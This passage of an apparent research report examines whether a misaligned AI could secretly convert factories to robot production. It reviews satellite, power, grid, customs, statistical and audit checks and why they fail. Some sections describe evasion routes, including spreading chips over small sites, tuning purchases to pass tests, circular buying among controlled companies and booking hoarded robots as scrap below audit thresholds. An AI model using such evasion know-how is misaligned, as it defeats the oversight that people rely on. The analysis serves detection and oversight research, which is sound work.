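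The evidence for the exact threshold is thin. It comes largely from one test of a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. With only four sites, a program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss all of them about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the explanation based on cooling equipment makes sense without the test, so the threshold is probably about right.

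Better chips will make the threshold less useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and notes that chip performance per watt is improving about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, the same computing power would need only 10 megawatts after

ln(130/10) / ln(1.6) ≈ 5.5 years.

A site that is easy to find today could then be near the limit of what satellites can pick out.

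The computers needed to run a factory may already use too little power to give it away. Binder's central figures implied only about 4 megawatts for a plant with 12,000 workers, and a car plant has cooling equipment and a substation anyway. The servers' cooling would be hard to miss only near the top of his range.

### Chips without a known owner

Investigators can tell from sales records that chips are missing without knowing where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million untraced.

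One estimate of the largest hidden cluster has an upper limit of a million chips. At about a kilowatt per chip, a cluster that size would draw a gigawatt, as much as the largest AI data centres in the world, so it would be hard to hide in one place. Spread over 1,000 sites of a megawatt each, the same chips would be much harder to find, because there are between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres of at least that size. They would also be harder to use together for one large training run, though this would matter less to an AI that only wanted to run many copies of itself.

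More optimistic writers expect purchase records to expose even secret government projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that classified programmes will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. This is plausible because TSMC manufactures nearly all advanced chips, and only three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory they need. Industrial gearboxes and motors come from many more suppliers, so a register of factory equipment purchases would be far larger and less complete.

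Customs data also doesn't show what goods will be used for. An import declaration normally lists the goods, their value, the sender and the recipient, so investigators can notice when a small company has bought a surprising amount of machinery. But the declaration describes a gearbox the same way whether it is for a packing line or a robot, and sales within a country don't require one.

### What heat and electricity use can show

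Thermal satellites measure infrared radiation from warm surfaces, so they can help distinguish a site that is running from one that is empty. SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, and says it revealed activity in the cooling systems and substations. SatVu sells such images, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and it chose one of the largest data centres in the US. Foundries and glassworks are also hot, so a warm factory roof would attract little attention.

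Electricity use is harder to disguise, at least from the company that supplies it. A data centre's load is high and steady day and night, whereas an office's falls in the evening. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects inspection to be straightforward once the authorities know a site is using an anomalous amount of power. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills, chip plants and chemical works also run around the clock. At 10 megawatts, a data centre would be one of many such customers. A site can also generate its own power. Some naval reactors produce over 100 megawatts, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* does not rule out a state secretly powering a large data centre.

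Some researchers have tried to recognise AI from fluctuations in its power use. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method of tracking this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. On simulated data from a meter at a known site, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. Against the most effective disguise tested, it detected at least 87% of runs over a day.

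These are the best results of any search method discussed here, but they depend on knowing where to put the meter. The method also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other loads with a similar cycle can set it off. Factory machines could do this, since many of them repeat a movement every second or so.

Measurements across the wider grid are less reliable. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) looked for AI loads rising and falling together in the data that grid operators use to monitor their equipment. It flagged 52% of the periods in which this happened, but also 20.8% of those in which it didn't. If it happened in one period out of a hundred, only about one alarm in 40 would be correct. An operator could reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger signal, but would then miss more real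 cases.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect better results from combining methods that don't fail for the same reasons. For example, a building that looks ordinary may use too much electricity, and one with its own power supply may have conspicuous chimneys or fuel deliveries. Combining methods would help most with data centres, which differ from ordinary buildings in appearance and power use. A factory's appearance and power use could both seem normal.

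### A data centre on the seabed

Some people worry that a government could hide computers under the sea, where satellites can't photograph them. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined an underwater site with 100,000 H100 chips, which would use 150 to 200 megawatts and probably consist of 75 to 100 sealed pods.

All that power would warm the water, but perhaps not enough to notice. If water flows past the pods at speed *v*, and the heat spreads over a width *w* and a depth *h*, the temperature rises by

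Δ*T* = *P* / (*C* × *v* × *w* × *h*),

where *P* is the power and *C* is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, about 4.2 million joules. In a calm lake with 150 megawatts, a flow of half a centimetre a second, a width of 300 metres and a depth of 35, the rise would be about 0.7°C. Natural variation in sea surface temperature is about 0.3 to 0.5°C even where it is low, so a satellite might notice. In most open coastal water the flow is much faster, and the extra warmth would be lost in the natural variation.

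Microphones would have a slightly better chance. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater sensor could detect this hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away. The sensor would usually have to be inside the other country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the sound alone would not be enough to identify its source.

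Building the site would be much more conspicuous than running it. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and observers can track them by satellite. Perhaps 20 to 30 of these ships can handle the heavy power cables. Few shipyards can make the pods. Large training runs also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Sending ships to fix such faults would attract attention, and leaving them unfixed would require a lot of spare equipment.

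Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is an unlikely hiding place because easier ones exist on land. They think the easiest is an ordinary-looking industrial building, where deliveries and staff coming and going would surprise nobody. A converted factory would have this advantage without being disguised.

### Nuclear plants that governments tried to hide

Few data centre owners have tried to hide their sites, so surveys of data centres don't show how long a determined owner could keep one secret. Some governments did try to hide nuclear programmes, and foreign intelligence agencies searched hard for them. The dates below are approximate because the governments concerned have not published full accounts and some intelligence agencies knew more than they said at the time.

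| Site or programme | Work began | Exposed | How it came out | Years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic uranium separation | About 1982 | 1991 | A defector, then inspectors after the Gulf War | About 9 |
| Syria's Al Kibar reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | Photographs from inside the building | About 6 |
| Iran's Natanz enrichment plant | About 2000 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group | About 2 |
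| Iran's Fordow enrichment plant | 2006 or 2007 | 2009 | Foreign intelligence, then Iran's own declaration | 2 to 3 |

Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme used large magnets to separate the type of uranium needed for a bomb. The US had used the same method in the 1940s and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few people expected anyone to revive it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Tuwaitha, the main nuclear research centre, but they went there to check material Iraq had declared and did not discover the secret work. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, a defector described the programme, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries taking the magnet equipment away. Iraq's defeat gave inspectors far more freedom to search than they would have in most countries.

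The Syrian case shows that a satellite can photograph a building for years without analysts knowing what it is. Syria had enclosed its reactor in what looked from outside like an ordinary box-shaped building. American analysts had noticed the building but were unsure of its purpose. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside, which showed parts of a reactor similar to one in North Korea, and it bombed the building that September. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

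An exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the Natanz plant at a press conference in August 2002. Whether the group learned of it from its own contacts or from a foreign intelligence service is still disputed. In September 2009, Iran told the IAEA about Fordow, a plant under a mountain. American, British and French intelligence already knew of it, and the three countries' leaders announced it publicly a few days later. It had been hidden from the public for two or three years, and from those agencies for less time.

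People were important in at least two of the four cases and possibly in all of them. Satellite images were most useful once somebody had explained what to look for. They can be enough on their own when a site has a distinctive shape and stands in the open, as missile silos do. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes how private groups used commercial images to disclose Chinese missile sites, whether or not Beijing wanted them disclosed.

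Official targets for detection are higher than this record might suggest. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) bases its model on an IAEA standard of detecting significant diversions of nuclear material about 90% of the time, and applies the same figure to undeclared enrichment. But finding a plant that a government has hidden is a very different task from counting material at one it has declared. Inspectors in Iraq were counting material at declared sites when they missed the undeclared ones.

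The list also leaves out every programme that nobody has found, which makes hidden sites look easier to find than they are. Suppose 100 sites each have a 30% chance of discovery every year, and another 100 each have a 2% chance. After ten years, searchers would have found about 97 of the first group and 18 of the second. About 84% of the 115 known cases would come from the first group, so anyone studying them might conclude that most sites are found within a few years, even though 82 sites in the second group would still be operating undiscovered. Nobody knows whether a group of such hard-to-find nuclear plants exists, but an average taken from the four cases above can't rule it out.

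### Bitcoin mining in China after the ban

Bitcoin miners are a closer match for many small industrial sites. They use a lot of electricity to run computers that compete to add entries to Bitcoin's public ledger and earn new coins. China cracked down on mining in May and June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of world mining was zero that July and August, about 22% in September, and about 21% in January 2022.

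The Cambridge researchers get their figures from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the income. Pools can record the internet address each miner connects from. The researchers thought it unlikely that a fifth of the world's mining had stopped and restarted within two months. They thought it more likely that many miners had stayed in China and routed their connections through other countries, and that some later became less careful about hiding their location. The true share is uncertain because the estimates cover only the pools that cooperate, and miners elsewhere can also appear to be in China.

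If the whole network was using 10 to 15 gigawatts at the time, a fifth of it was 2 to 3 gigawatts, hundreds of times the 4 megawatts in the factory example. The mining continued in a country with strict controls and a government that strongly wanted to stop it. Most of it was presumably spread over many sites. Outsiders could tell that the mining existed because every miner had to connect to a shared network, but this didn't show which buildings held the machines.

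China's grid companies and local officials could have found many of these mining sites, and did find some. Some companies and officials may have tolerated mining because it brought in money, so the figures don't separate sites that nobody noticed from those that somebody noticed and left alone.

### How much of this applies to a factory

A converted factory would need far more physical equipment than AI research does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes because it needs relatively few chips, and chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Robots also need motors, gearboxes, steel and workshops. Judged by size alone, a redesign should be easier to notice than a secret AI laboratory, and perhaps as easy to notice as a secret enrichment plant.

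Finding an undeclared reactor is almost enough to show that its purpose is illicit, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to build one in secret. Factories, however, install robots for many legitimate reasons. A drum-filling plant converted by a misaligned AI would not need a disguise, as Syria's reactor did, because it would already look like an ordinary building. Searchers would have to pick it out from thousands of similar conversions, and none of the satellite or power methods described above was designed to reveal why a factory was converted.

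Converting a factory indoors, as Tesla did at Fremont, also avoids much of the outdoor construction, which is the stage when searchers do best. The Federation of American Scientists found satellite images better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, and Teague and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the seabed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers secret rooms inside data centres that a country has declared. It suggests that inspectors compare the building with its plans and use cameras to detect construction inside. No treaty obliges factory owners to accept this, although building inspectors already check some of the same things.

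Intelligence agencies looking for secret nuclear sites also had a short list of suspects. They watched Iraq and Iran because those governments had motives, known scientists and a record of buying sensitive equipment. A misaligned AI could be working through any company that uses it, including one with an excellent reputation. But Iraq and Syria had armies, secret police and border controls to help them hide their facilities. An AI working through an ordinary company can't lock up an engineer who talks or turn away a fire inspector, at least not without raising suspicion.

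A misaligned AI's hidden project would probably differ most from a human one in its exposure to informants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human intelligence (spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews) as highly feasible and ready within a year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds sting operations to catch people willing to work on secret projects, and secure channels for whistleblowers. All of these depend on finding someone who knows about the project. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller data centres employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces, and an AI with capable robots could reduce the number of people further.

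For now, a misaligned AI would need many people, as the repairs to Meta's chips show. But many people in a nuclear programme knew they were making something secret, even if they saw only part of it. Someone who installs a robot line for an AI may have no secret to tell, so offering money or legal protection would not help them come forward. Investigators could still learn something by asking workers at several plants about the same details, such as who chose the machines and whether anyone had objected to a design and been overruled.

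## Whether economic statistics could separate it from ordinary investment

Someone looking for one suspicious conversion among thousands might start with the figures governments already collect. Rich countries publish data on business spending on buildings and machines, imports and exports, and industrial electricity use. A large enough redesign would raise some of these figures. Whether anyone would notice depends on how accurate the figures are and how much other investment is happening at the same time.

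### How statisticians count investment

Statisticians measure investment mostly by asking companies about it. In the United States, the Census Bureau uses the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which replaced seven older surveys from 2023. The sample is about 385,000 businesses, according to the bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Annual Integrated Economic Survey Data* (2026). The law requires these businesses to answer questions about revenue, payroll, capital spending and robotic equipment.

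Survey answers take a long time to be published as statistics. The bureau first published the survey's capital spending figures for 2023 on 30 April 2026, 28 months after the year ended. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Capital Expenditures for the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2026) calls the figures experimental and warns that they may not meet all the bureau's quality standards. Later editions will probably come out faster. But according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Information for Respondents*, collection for the older capital spending survey began about three months after the end of the year and lasted another nine. If the 28-month delay were repeated, Tesla's 2026 spending at Fremont would enter the statistics in spring 2029.

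An AI's redesign of factories would also be hard to find in the U.S. Census Bureau's statistics. For manufacturing, the bureau publishes national totals for narrow industries, such as car making, but state totals only for broader groups. Where one company dominates an industry in a state, as Tesla does in California, the bureau may have to withhold the figure to keep that company's answers confidential. Bureau employees are sworn to secrecy for life, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions for the Annual Integrated Economic Survey (AIES)*. The law also restricts the answers to statistical uses, so an employee who noticed something odd about a plant could not simply tell an investigator.

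The survey is getting bigger but less detailed. In March 2026 the expected number of yearly responses rose from 305,340 to 358,750, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2026). The bureau's *Supporting Statement A* explains that, starting with the survey for 2025, only some companies will get the detailed questions on capital spending. The bureau is also dropping its questions on software spending, finance leases and the assets a company already owns, and will ask companies to separate buildings from equipment only once every five years. These changes are meant to save companies time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) had asked for basic coverage of AI investment, which would at least have given analysts a total to compare with other sources.

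The data are weakest for small companies. For the older survey, the U.S. Census Bureau expected about 90% of the published total to come from companies that had answered, because large companies answer more often than small ones. An AI that spread its purchases over many small firms would therefore be using the companies whose spending statisticians most often have to estimate.

Other American figures appear much sooner, but each has a gap that matters here:

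| Figure | Who reports | Usual delay | What an investigator would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction spending | Owners of a sample of building projects | About a month | Production machinery installed in the building |
| Factory orders and shipments | Manufacturers that volunteer | About five weeks | Firms that don't answer; anything about a single plant |
| Imports and exports | Traders, through customs declarations | About five weeks | Purchases within the country; what the goods are for |
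| Electricity sales | Electricity suppliers | About two months | The use of any single customer |

Construction statistics would have left out most of what Tesla did at Fremont, because the company put new machines into a building it already had.

### How large the ordinary errors are

Investment figures published quickly can rest on incomplete survey responses. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) released its first estimate for January to March 2026 in mid-May, when only 60.2% of the companies in its capital spending survey had replied, according to ONS's *Business investment in the UK* (2026). The previous edition gives a response rate of 62.5% for the quarter before. The average for first estimates since 2022 is 63.0%, rising to 77.5% by the time of the revised estimate.

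Large projects cause the most difficulty because companies tend to report them late. The ONS therefore added £2.1 billion to its first estimate to cover spending that companies had not yet reported. The statistics regulator has also questioned whether the survey properly represents British business, and the ONS was still working on this when it published a later progress report.

EnergyExch's *UK Revised Business Investment q/q*, a page for energy traders, lists the first and revised growth rates for eight recent quarters. On average the two differ by 1.3 percentage points. The Office for National Statistics first reported a 4.0% fall for the second quarter of 2025, then revised this to a 1.1% fall. In two of the eight quarters, the revision changed a small fall to a rise.

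Tesla has not published the cost of converting Fremont. Its total capital spending, including chips and batteries, was $4.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Trades Flat After Hours Following Drop In Q3 Revenue*. American companies invest roughly $1 trillion a quarter, so if the conversion cost $1 billion, spread evenly over two quarters, it would have added about 0.05% to the total each quarter. If revisions to the American figures were only a tenth as large as the British ones, they would still average about $1.3 billion a quarter. No analyst knows enough about the rest of the economy to isolate an extra $500 million a quarter.

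### What everyone else is building

The current boom in data centres makes it harder to distinguish a misaligned AI's projects from ordinary investment in economic statistics. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier.

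Even people who add up these companies' public accounts get different totals. Fitzgerald puts spending in the first nine months at over $515 billion, while a Turkish article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, puts it at $496.7 billion. The most likely reason is that they treat leased equipment differently. The gap of more than $18 billion is almost as large as Tesla's planned spending for the whole year. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* gives the Financial Times's count of $207 billion for the third quarter, a few billion below Fitzgerald's.

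Spending plans also change by billions of dollars for ordinary reasons. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Tesla's finance chief attributed a $5 billion cut to "managing our capital deployment efficiently", according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance*. Investors generally have to accept such explanations, and a project the size of Fremont would be too small to require an explanation.

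Electricity use is rising too. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected the figure to more than double by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast in 2024 that US data centres would use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours in 2028. The gap between those two figures equals a constant load of about 29 gigawatts, enough for more than 7,000 plants to each run the 4 megawatts of robots and servers from the earlier factory example. A grid planner who saw demand rise faster than expected would have good reason to attribute the increase to data centres.

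Robots are more promising to count because there are fewer of them. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and about 5 million are now in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation, an industry association, expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. China installed 354,000 of the 2025 total, and the US installed almost 38,500, slightly more than the federation's preliminary count of 38,000, published in June in *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

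The factory example needed about 3,000 robots, which would be 8% of a year's American installations and 22% of the 13,500 that went to the car industry. The revision between June and September was only about 500 robots, so a single large conversion could show up clearly in the American figures. It would not stand out in China, where installations grew by almost 60,000 in a year, enough for about 20 such plants.

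Even if a jump in robot installations appeared in the statistics, analysts might attribute it to ordinary investment. Brazil's car industry installed almost 2,100 robots in 2025, about 1,400 more than in 2024. The International Federation of Robotics wrote that investments by Chinese carmakers were "most likely responsible" for the increase. That is probably right, but an analyst would give the same sort of explanation for a conversion with a hidden purpose, and nobody would have much reason to check it. The federation might also miss robots that a company made for its own use, because it relies largely on reports from firms that sell robots.

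### Electricity as a measure of hidden production

Economists have long tried to measure production that people leave out of official figures. Most of them were looking for untaxed work or for governments that exaggerate growth, not for a covert redesign. But an investigator would also want to do what they did, which is to compare what people report with physical evidence that is harder to falsify.

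Daniel Kaufmann and Aleksander Kaliberda (1996) used electricity to estimate the unofficial economy in former communist countries. Official output collapsed there in the early 1990s, but electricity use fell much less. They assumed that total output, reported or not, moves roughly in line with electricity use, and attributed the difference to unreported work. If the unofficial share of the economy starts at *s*₀, official output grows by *g*, and electricity use grows by *e*, the new share is

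*s*₁ = 1 − (1 − *s*₀)(1 + *g*) / (1 + *e*/*ε*),

where *ε* is the percentage change in electricity use that goes with a 1% change in output. Kaufmann and Kaliberda took *ε* to be close to 1. Using the same approach with Simon Johnson and Andrei Shleifer, Kaufmann later estimated that Ukraine's unofficial economy grew from 12% of output in 1989 to about 49% in 1995.

The answer depends heavily on *ε*. Suppose the unofficial share starts at 12%, official output falls by half and electricity use falls by a quarter. With *ε* = 1, the unofficial share rises to 41%. But a factory at half capacity still has to heat and light its building, so electricity use may fall more slowly than output. With *ε* = 0.5, the unofficial share stays at 12%. Friedrich Schneider and Dominik Enste (2000) listed other problems in a review of the field. A lot of untaxed work, such as hairdressing or childcare, needs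 little electricity, some businesses burn coal or gas, and machines become more efficient over time.

Electricity use should track robots' work better than hairdressers' work, since robots can't work without electricity. But the effect could be too small to stand out. Kaufmann and Kaliberda were looking for unrecorded activity that might amount to a third or a half of an economy. The US uses a little over 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, and an unusually hot summer can change that by 1% or so, which is equal to a constant load of nearly 5 gigawatts. About 1,200 converted plants would use that much at 4 megawatts each, as would about 43 plants at 110 megawatts each, the upper figure in the earlier example. National figures might reveal a programme of that size after it was well under way, but they wouldn't distinguish it from a few new data centres.

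### Lights at night

Satellites can measure how brightly a country shines at night, and brightness tends to rise as people get richer. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) found that a 10% increase in light goes with roughly a 3% increase in GDP.

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martínez (2022) tested whether authoritarian governments exaggerate growth by comparing reported GDP with satellite measurements of night-time light in 184 countries over about two decades. The same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP where people had fewer political freedoms, and differences in economic structure or in the quality of statistics did not explain this. He concluded that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 5% would be reported as about 6.75%.

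This is good evidence of a general pattern, because Martínez could average out errors over thousands of observations, but it is much weaker evidence about one country in one year. In a $30 trillion economy growing at 2%, exaggerating growth by 35% would amount to about $210 billion a year, some 200 times the assumed cost of the Fremont conversion.

Satellite measurements of night lights could miss a converted factory. The older satellites that Martínez relied on divide the ground into squares about a kilometre wide, and can't record further increases in city centres that are already very bright. Converting a factory's interior also adds no light outside. Because robots can work in the dark, a plant that replaced its night shift might turn off the car park lamps and look less busy than before.

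### Trade records that don't match

When goods cross a border, the exporting and importing countries both record them. If the records differ, somebody may have lied to one of the customs offices. Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei (2004) compared what Hong Kong recorded as exports to China with what China recorded as imports from Hong Kong, for well over a thousand kinds of product. Where the Chinese tax rate on a product was one percentage point higher, the gap between the two records was about 3% larger. Importers evaded the tax partly by declaring highly taxed goods as similar goods with a lower tax. Exporters had little reason to lie to customs in Hong Kong.

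The method works because Fisman and Wei could predict which products people would misreport. Without a prediction like that, an unexplained gap is weak evidence of misreporting, because records differ even when everyone reports honestly. Import values often include freight and insurance while export values don't, a ship may leave in December and arrive in January, and goods that pass through a third country may have the wrong destination on the form.

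For robot parts, these ordinary differences could easily be larger than the purchase. If the 300,000 planetary reducers in the earlier robot-plant example cost $200 each, the order would be worth $60 million. The international customs classification puts these gearboxes in the same six-digit category as gears and ball screws. If two countries traded $2 billion of such goods a year, a 5% difference due to freight would be $100 million.

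An AI could avoid this problem by declaring imports accurately. A company that imports 300,000 gearboxes and declares all of them creates no mismatch between the importer's and exporter's records. Trade records would be most useful against an AI that tried to hide a purchase, particularly if it falsified the importer's declaration but couldn't alter the exporter's.

### One covert case among 10,000

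Even if someone developed a good statistical test, most of the projects it flagged would probably be innocent, because covert projects are presumably very rare compared with legitimate ones that have the same statistical signature.

Take 10,000 automation projects, one of which serves an AI's hidden purpose. The test has a 90% chance of flagging the covert project and a false alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It would flag about 100 of the 9,999 legitimate projects. The chance that a flagged project is the covert one is therefore

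0.9 / (0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%.

An investigator would have to look into about a hundred companies to have a 90% chance of finding the right one. A second test that is just as good, and independent of the first, helps a great deal:

| Tests a project fails | Expected covert projects flagged | Expected legitimate projects flagged | Chance that a flagged project is covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.90 | 100 | 0.9% |
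| Two | 0.81 | 1 | 45% |
| Three | 0.73 | 0.01 | 99% |

Using two tests would usually leave an investigator with only one or two companies to visit, but it would also raise the chance of missing the covert project from 10% to 19%.

Real tests are unlikely to be independent. A legitimate new battery line, for instance, uses a lot of power and needs unusual machines, so it might fail both a test based on electricity and one based on imports. If 30% of the legitimate projects that failed the first test also failed the second, the chance that a project failing both was covert would be only 2.6%.

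A false alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic. The method for finding AI loads in grid data, described earlier, was only about 2.5 times as likely to flag a period it was meant to find as any other period. A factory test that accurate would raise the odds that a flagged project was the covert one from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,000. An AI that knew how a test worked could also change its purchases to pass. If that cut its chance of failing each of two independent tests from 90% to 20%, a rule that flagged only projects failing both would miss the covert project 96% of the time.

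Nobody has documented a covert redesign, so the base rate is unknown and may be zero, in which case every flag is a false alarm. Investigators could not measure the test's sensitivity without confirmed cases to try it on. They could estimate its false alarm rate by applying it to plants they had already checked thoroughly, which would at least show whether the list of suspects was short enough to be useful.

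A tip could help more than another test, because statistics are a poor way to find the first suspect plant but might be quite useful for narrowing a short list. If a whistleblower revealed that an AI had designed ten plants, and investigators had good reason to think that one of them had a hidden purpose, a plant flagged by the same test, with the same error rates, would be about 91% likely to be the covert one.

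### Inputs without matching sales

Most of the signatures considered so far would be the same for a covert plant and an honest one. A better candidate is a plant that keeps buying parts and materials but doesn't sell enough to account for them. Over any period,

inputs bought = inputs in goods sold + increase in stocks + scrap + inputs kept for the company's own use.

If a company buys 300,000 reducers, puts six in each robot and sells 40,000 robots, 60,000 reducers are unaccounted for, enough for another 10,000 robots. The company might have stored them or ruined some in production, or it might have built 10,000 robots and kept them. Honest manufacturers don't usually keep a fifth of what they make, so this gap would be far more informative than a large power bill.

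A company can have an innocent reason to accumulate inputs without sales, as Tesla currently does with its robots. Musk says that most of the equipment needed to make a million robots a year is already at Fremont, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. But Tesla does not plan to deliver robots to other companies until around the end of 2027, and it intends to put 10,000 to 20,000 of them in its internal training programme, the "Optimus Academy", first. At the $30,000 that Binder assumes for a mass-produced robot, Tesla would keep up to $600 million worth for its own use. A search for inputs without sales should therefore flag Fremont, but the result would not be evidence of an AI's plot.

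The large technology companies would also fail a simple version of the test. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Amazon expects to sell computing power from its new data centres later. An investor could wait a few years to see whether the sales arrive, and a gap between spending and sales would be more suspicious if it lasted longer than the owners' explanation could account for. But a covert project could continue during those years.

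National accounts can't distinguish such a redesign from ordinary investment at a single company. Statisticians compare how much of each product an economy supplies with how much it uses, and adjust the figures to match when they differ. This is sensible when most mismatches are survey errors, but it could also remove a real discrepancy. The US measures its economy by both spending and income, and the two totals have at times differed by more than 1% of GDP, which would now be over $300 billion.

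Tax offices are in a better position to notice. In a country with value-added tax, a business pays tax on what it sells and claims back the tax on what it buys. A business that keeps buying much more than it sells will keep claiming refunds, and tax officials already look at such companies because some are frauds. New factories and exporters claim refunds too, so officials would have many innocent cases to work through. The US has no value-added tax, so Tesla's new line would not lead to a refund claim there.

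An AI that controlled several companies could have them buy from one another. For example, a machine shop could sell parts to a robot maker, which sells robots to a builder, which builds another machine shop. Each company would have customers and plausible accounts, but the group would sell very little to anyone else. An official could detect this by combining the companies' records and measuring their sales outside the group. Countries that require electronic invoices, such as Italy and Chile, have much of the data for this. An honest supply chain that is expanding quickly may look similar for a while, so the official would also want to know who was paying for the group's losses.

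A profitable business wouldn't need the circle. If it sold most of its robots at ordinary prices and spent the profit on more factories, its purchases would match its sales, its investors would be satisfied and its tax returns would be accurate. Comparing purchases with sales is therefore better suited to finding an AI that hoards robots than one that grows by selling them. The business might still keep a few hundred robots for itself and record them as scrap, and somebody would have to count the robots at the plant to find out.

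## Whether audits hold when an AI keeps the records

Most large companies must have outside accountants audit their accounts every year, and these auditors count physical items and compare the count with the books. They might still miss a few hundred robots that a company had quietly kept, because the audit starts from records that an AI may have written. The auditor's job is to judge whether the accounts give investors a fair picture of the company's finances, so nobody asks the auditor to find out why the company wanted a machine.

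### What an auditor tests

Auditors can't read every invoice at a large company, so they check a sample and use it to estimate the errors in the rest. In the US, auditors of listed companies follow the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB's sampling rule, *AS 2315*, includes an example in which an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements totaling $3,000. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimated overstatement of $60,000. The auditor then compares this with the tolerable misstatement, the largest error an account can contain without making the company's financial statements seriously misleading.

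Auditors treat an error as seriously misleading if it is material. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* uses the US Supreme Court's definition, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the overall picture. Many auditors start with a threshold of about 5% of yearly pre-tax profit. For a company with $1 billion in pre-tax profit, the threshold would be $50 million, so the company could wrongly write off almost 1,700 robots worth $30,000 each as scrap before reaching it. But an auditor who finds that even a small error was deliberate has to ask what else may be wrong.

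Auditors also ask outsiders to confirm entries in the books. A bank confirms the balance of an account, and a customer confirms how much it owes. This is a good way to catch invented customers, but the PCAOB warns that confirming the debts in the books won't reveal debts that the company left out. Sampling has the same limitation. To find a missing entry, the auditor has to start from another source, such as shipping documents or later payments.

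Any of these checks could miss a purchase that the company really made and paid for but described misleadingly. Suppose the drum-filling plant buys motors for its valves and records them as a safety improvement. An auditor who picks that invoice will find an order, a delivery note, a payment and a motor on the valve. The motor may also make the plant safer. If ten such purchases were hidden among 10,000, a random sample of 100 would have about a 10% chance of including at least one, and the auditor would probably approve any that were included.

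Auditors have a duty to look for fraud that makes a company's accounts materially wrong. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, emphasises in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* that they should keep fraud in mind when they assess a company's risks. But an accurate record of a machine bought for a secret reason doesn't make the accounts materially wrong, so this duty doesn't cover it.

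### How company frauds come to light

Some of the best data on how long false records last come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases, described by ACFE members, in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. The median fraud lasted 12 months before it was discovered. A third were discovered within six months, but 5% lasted more than five years.

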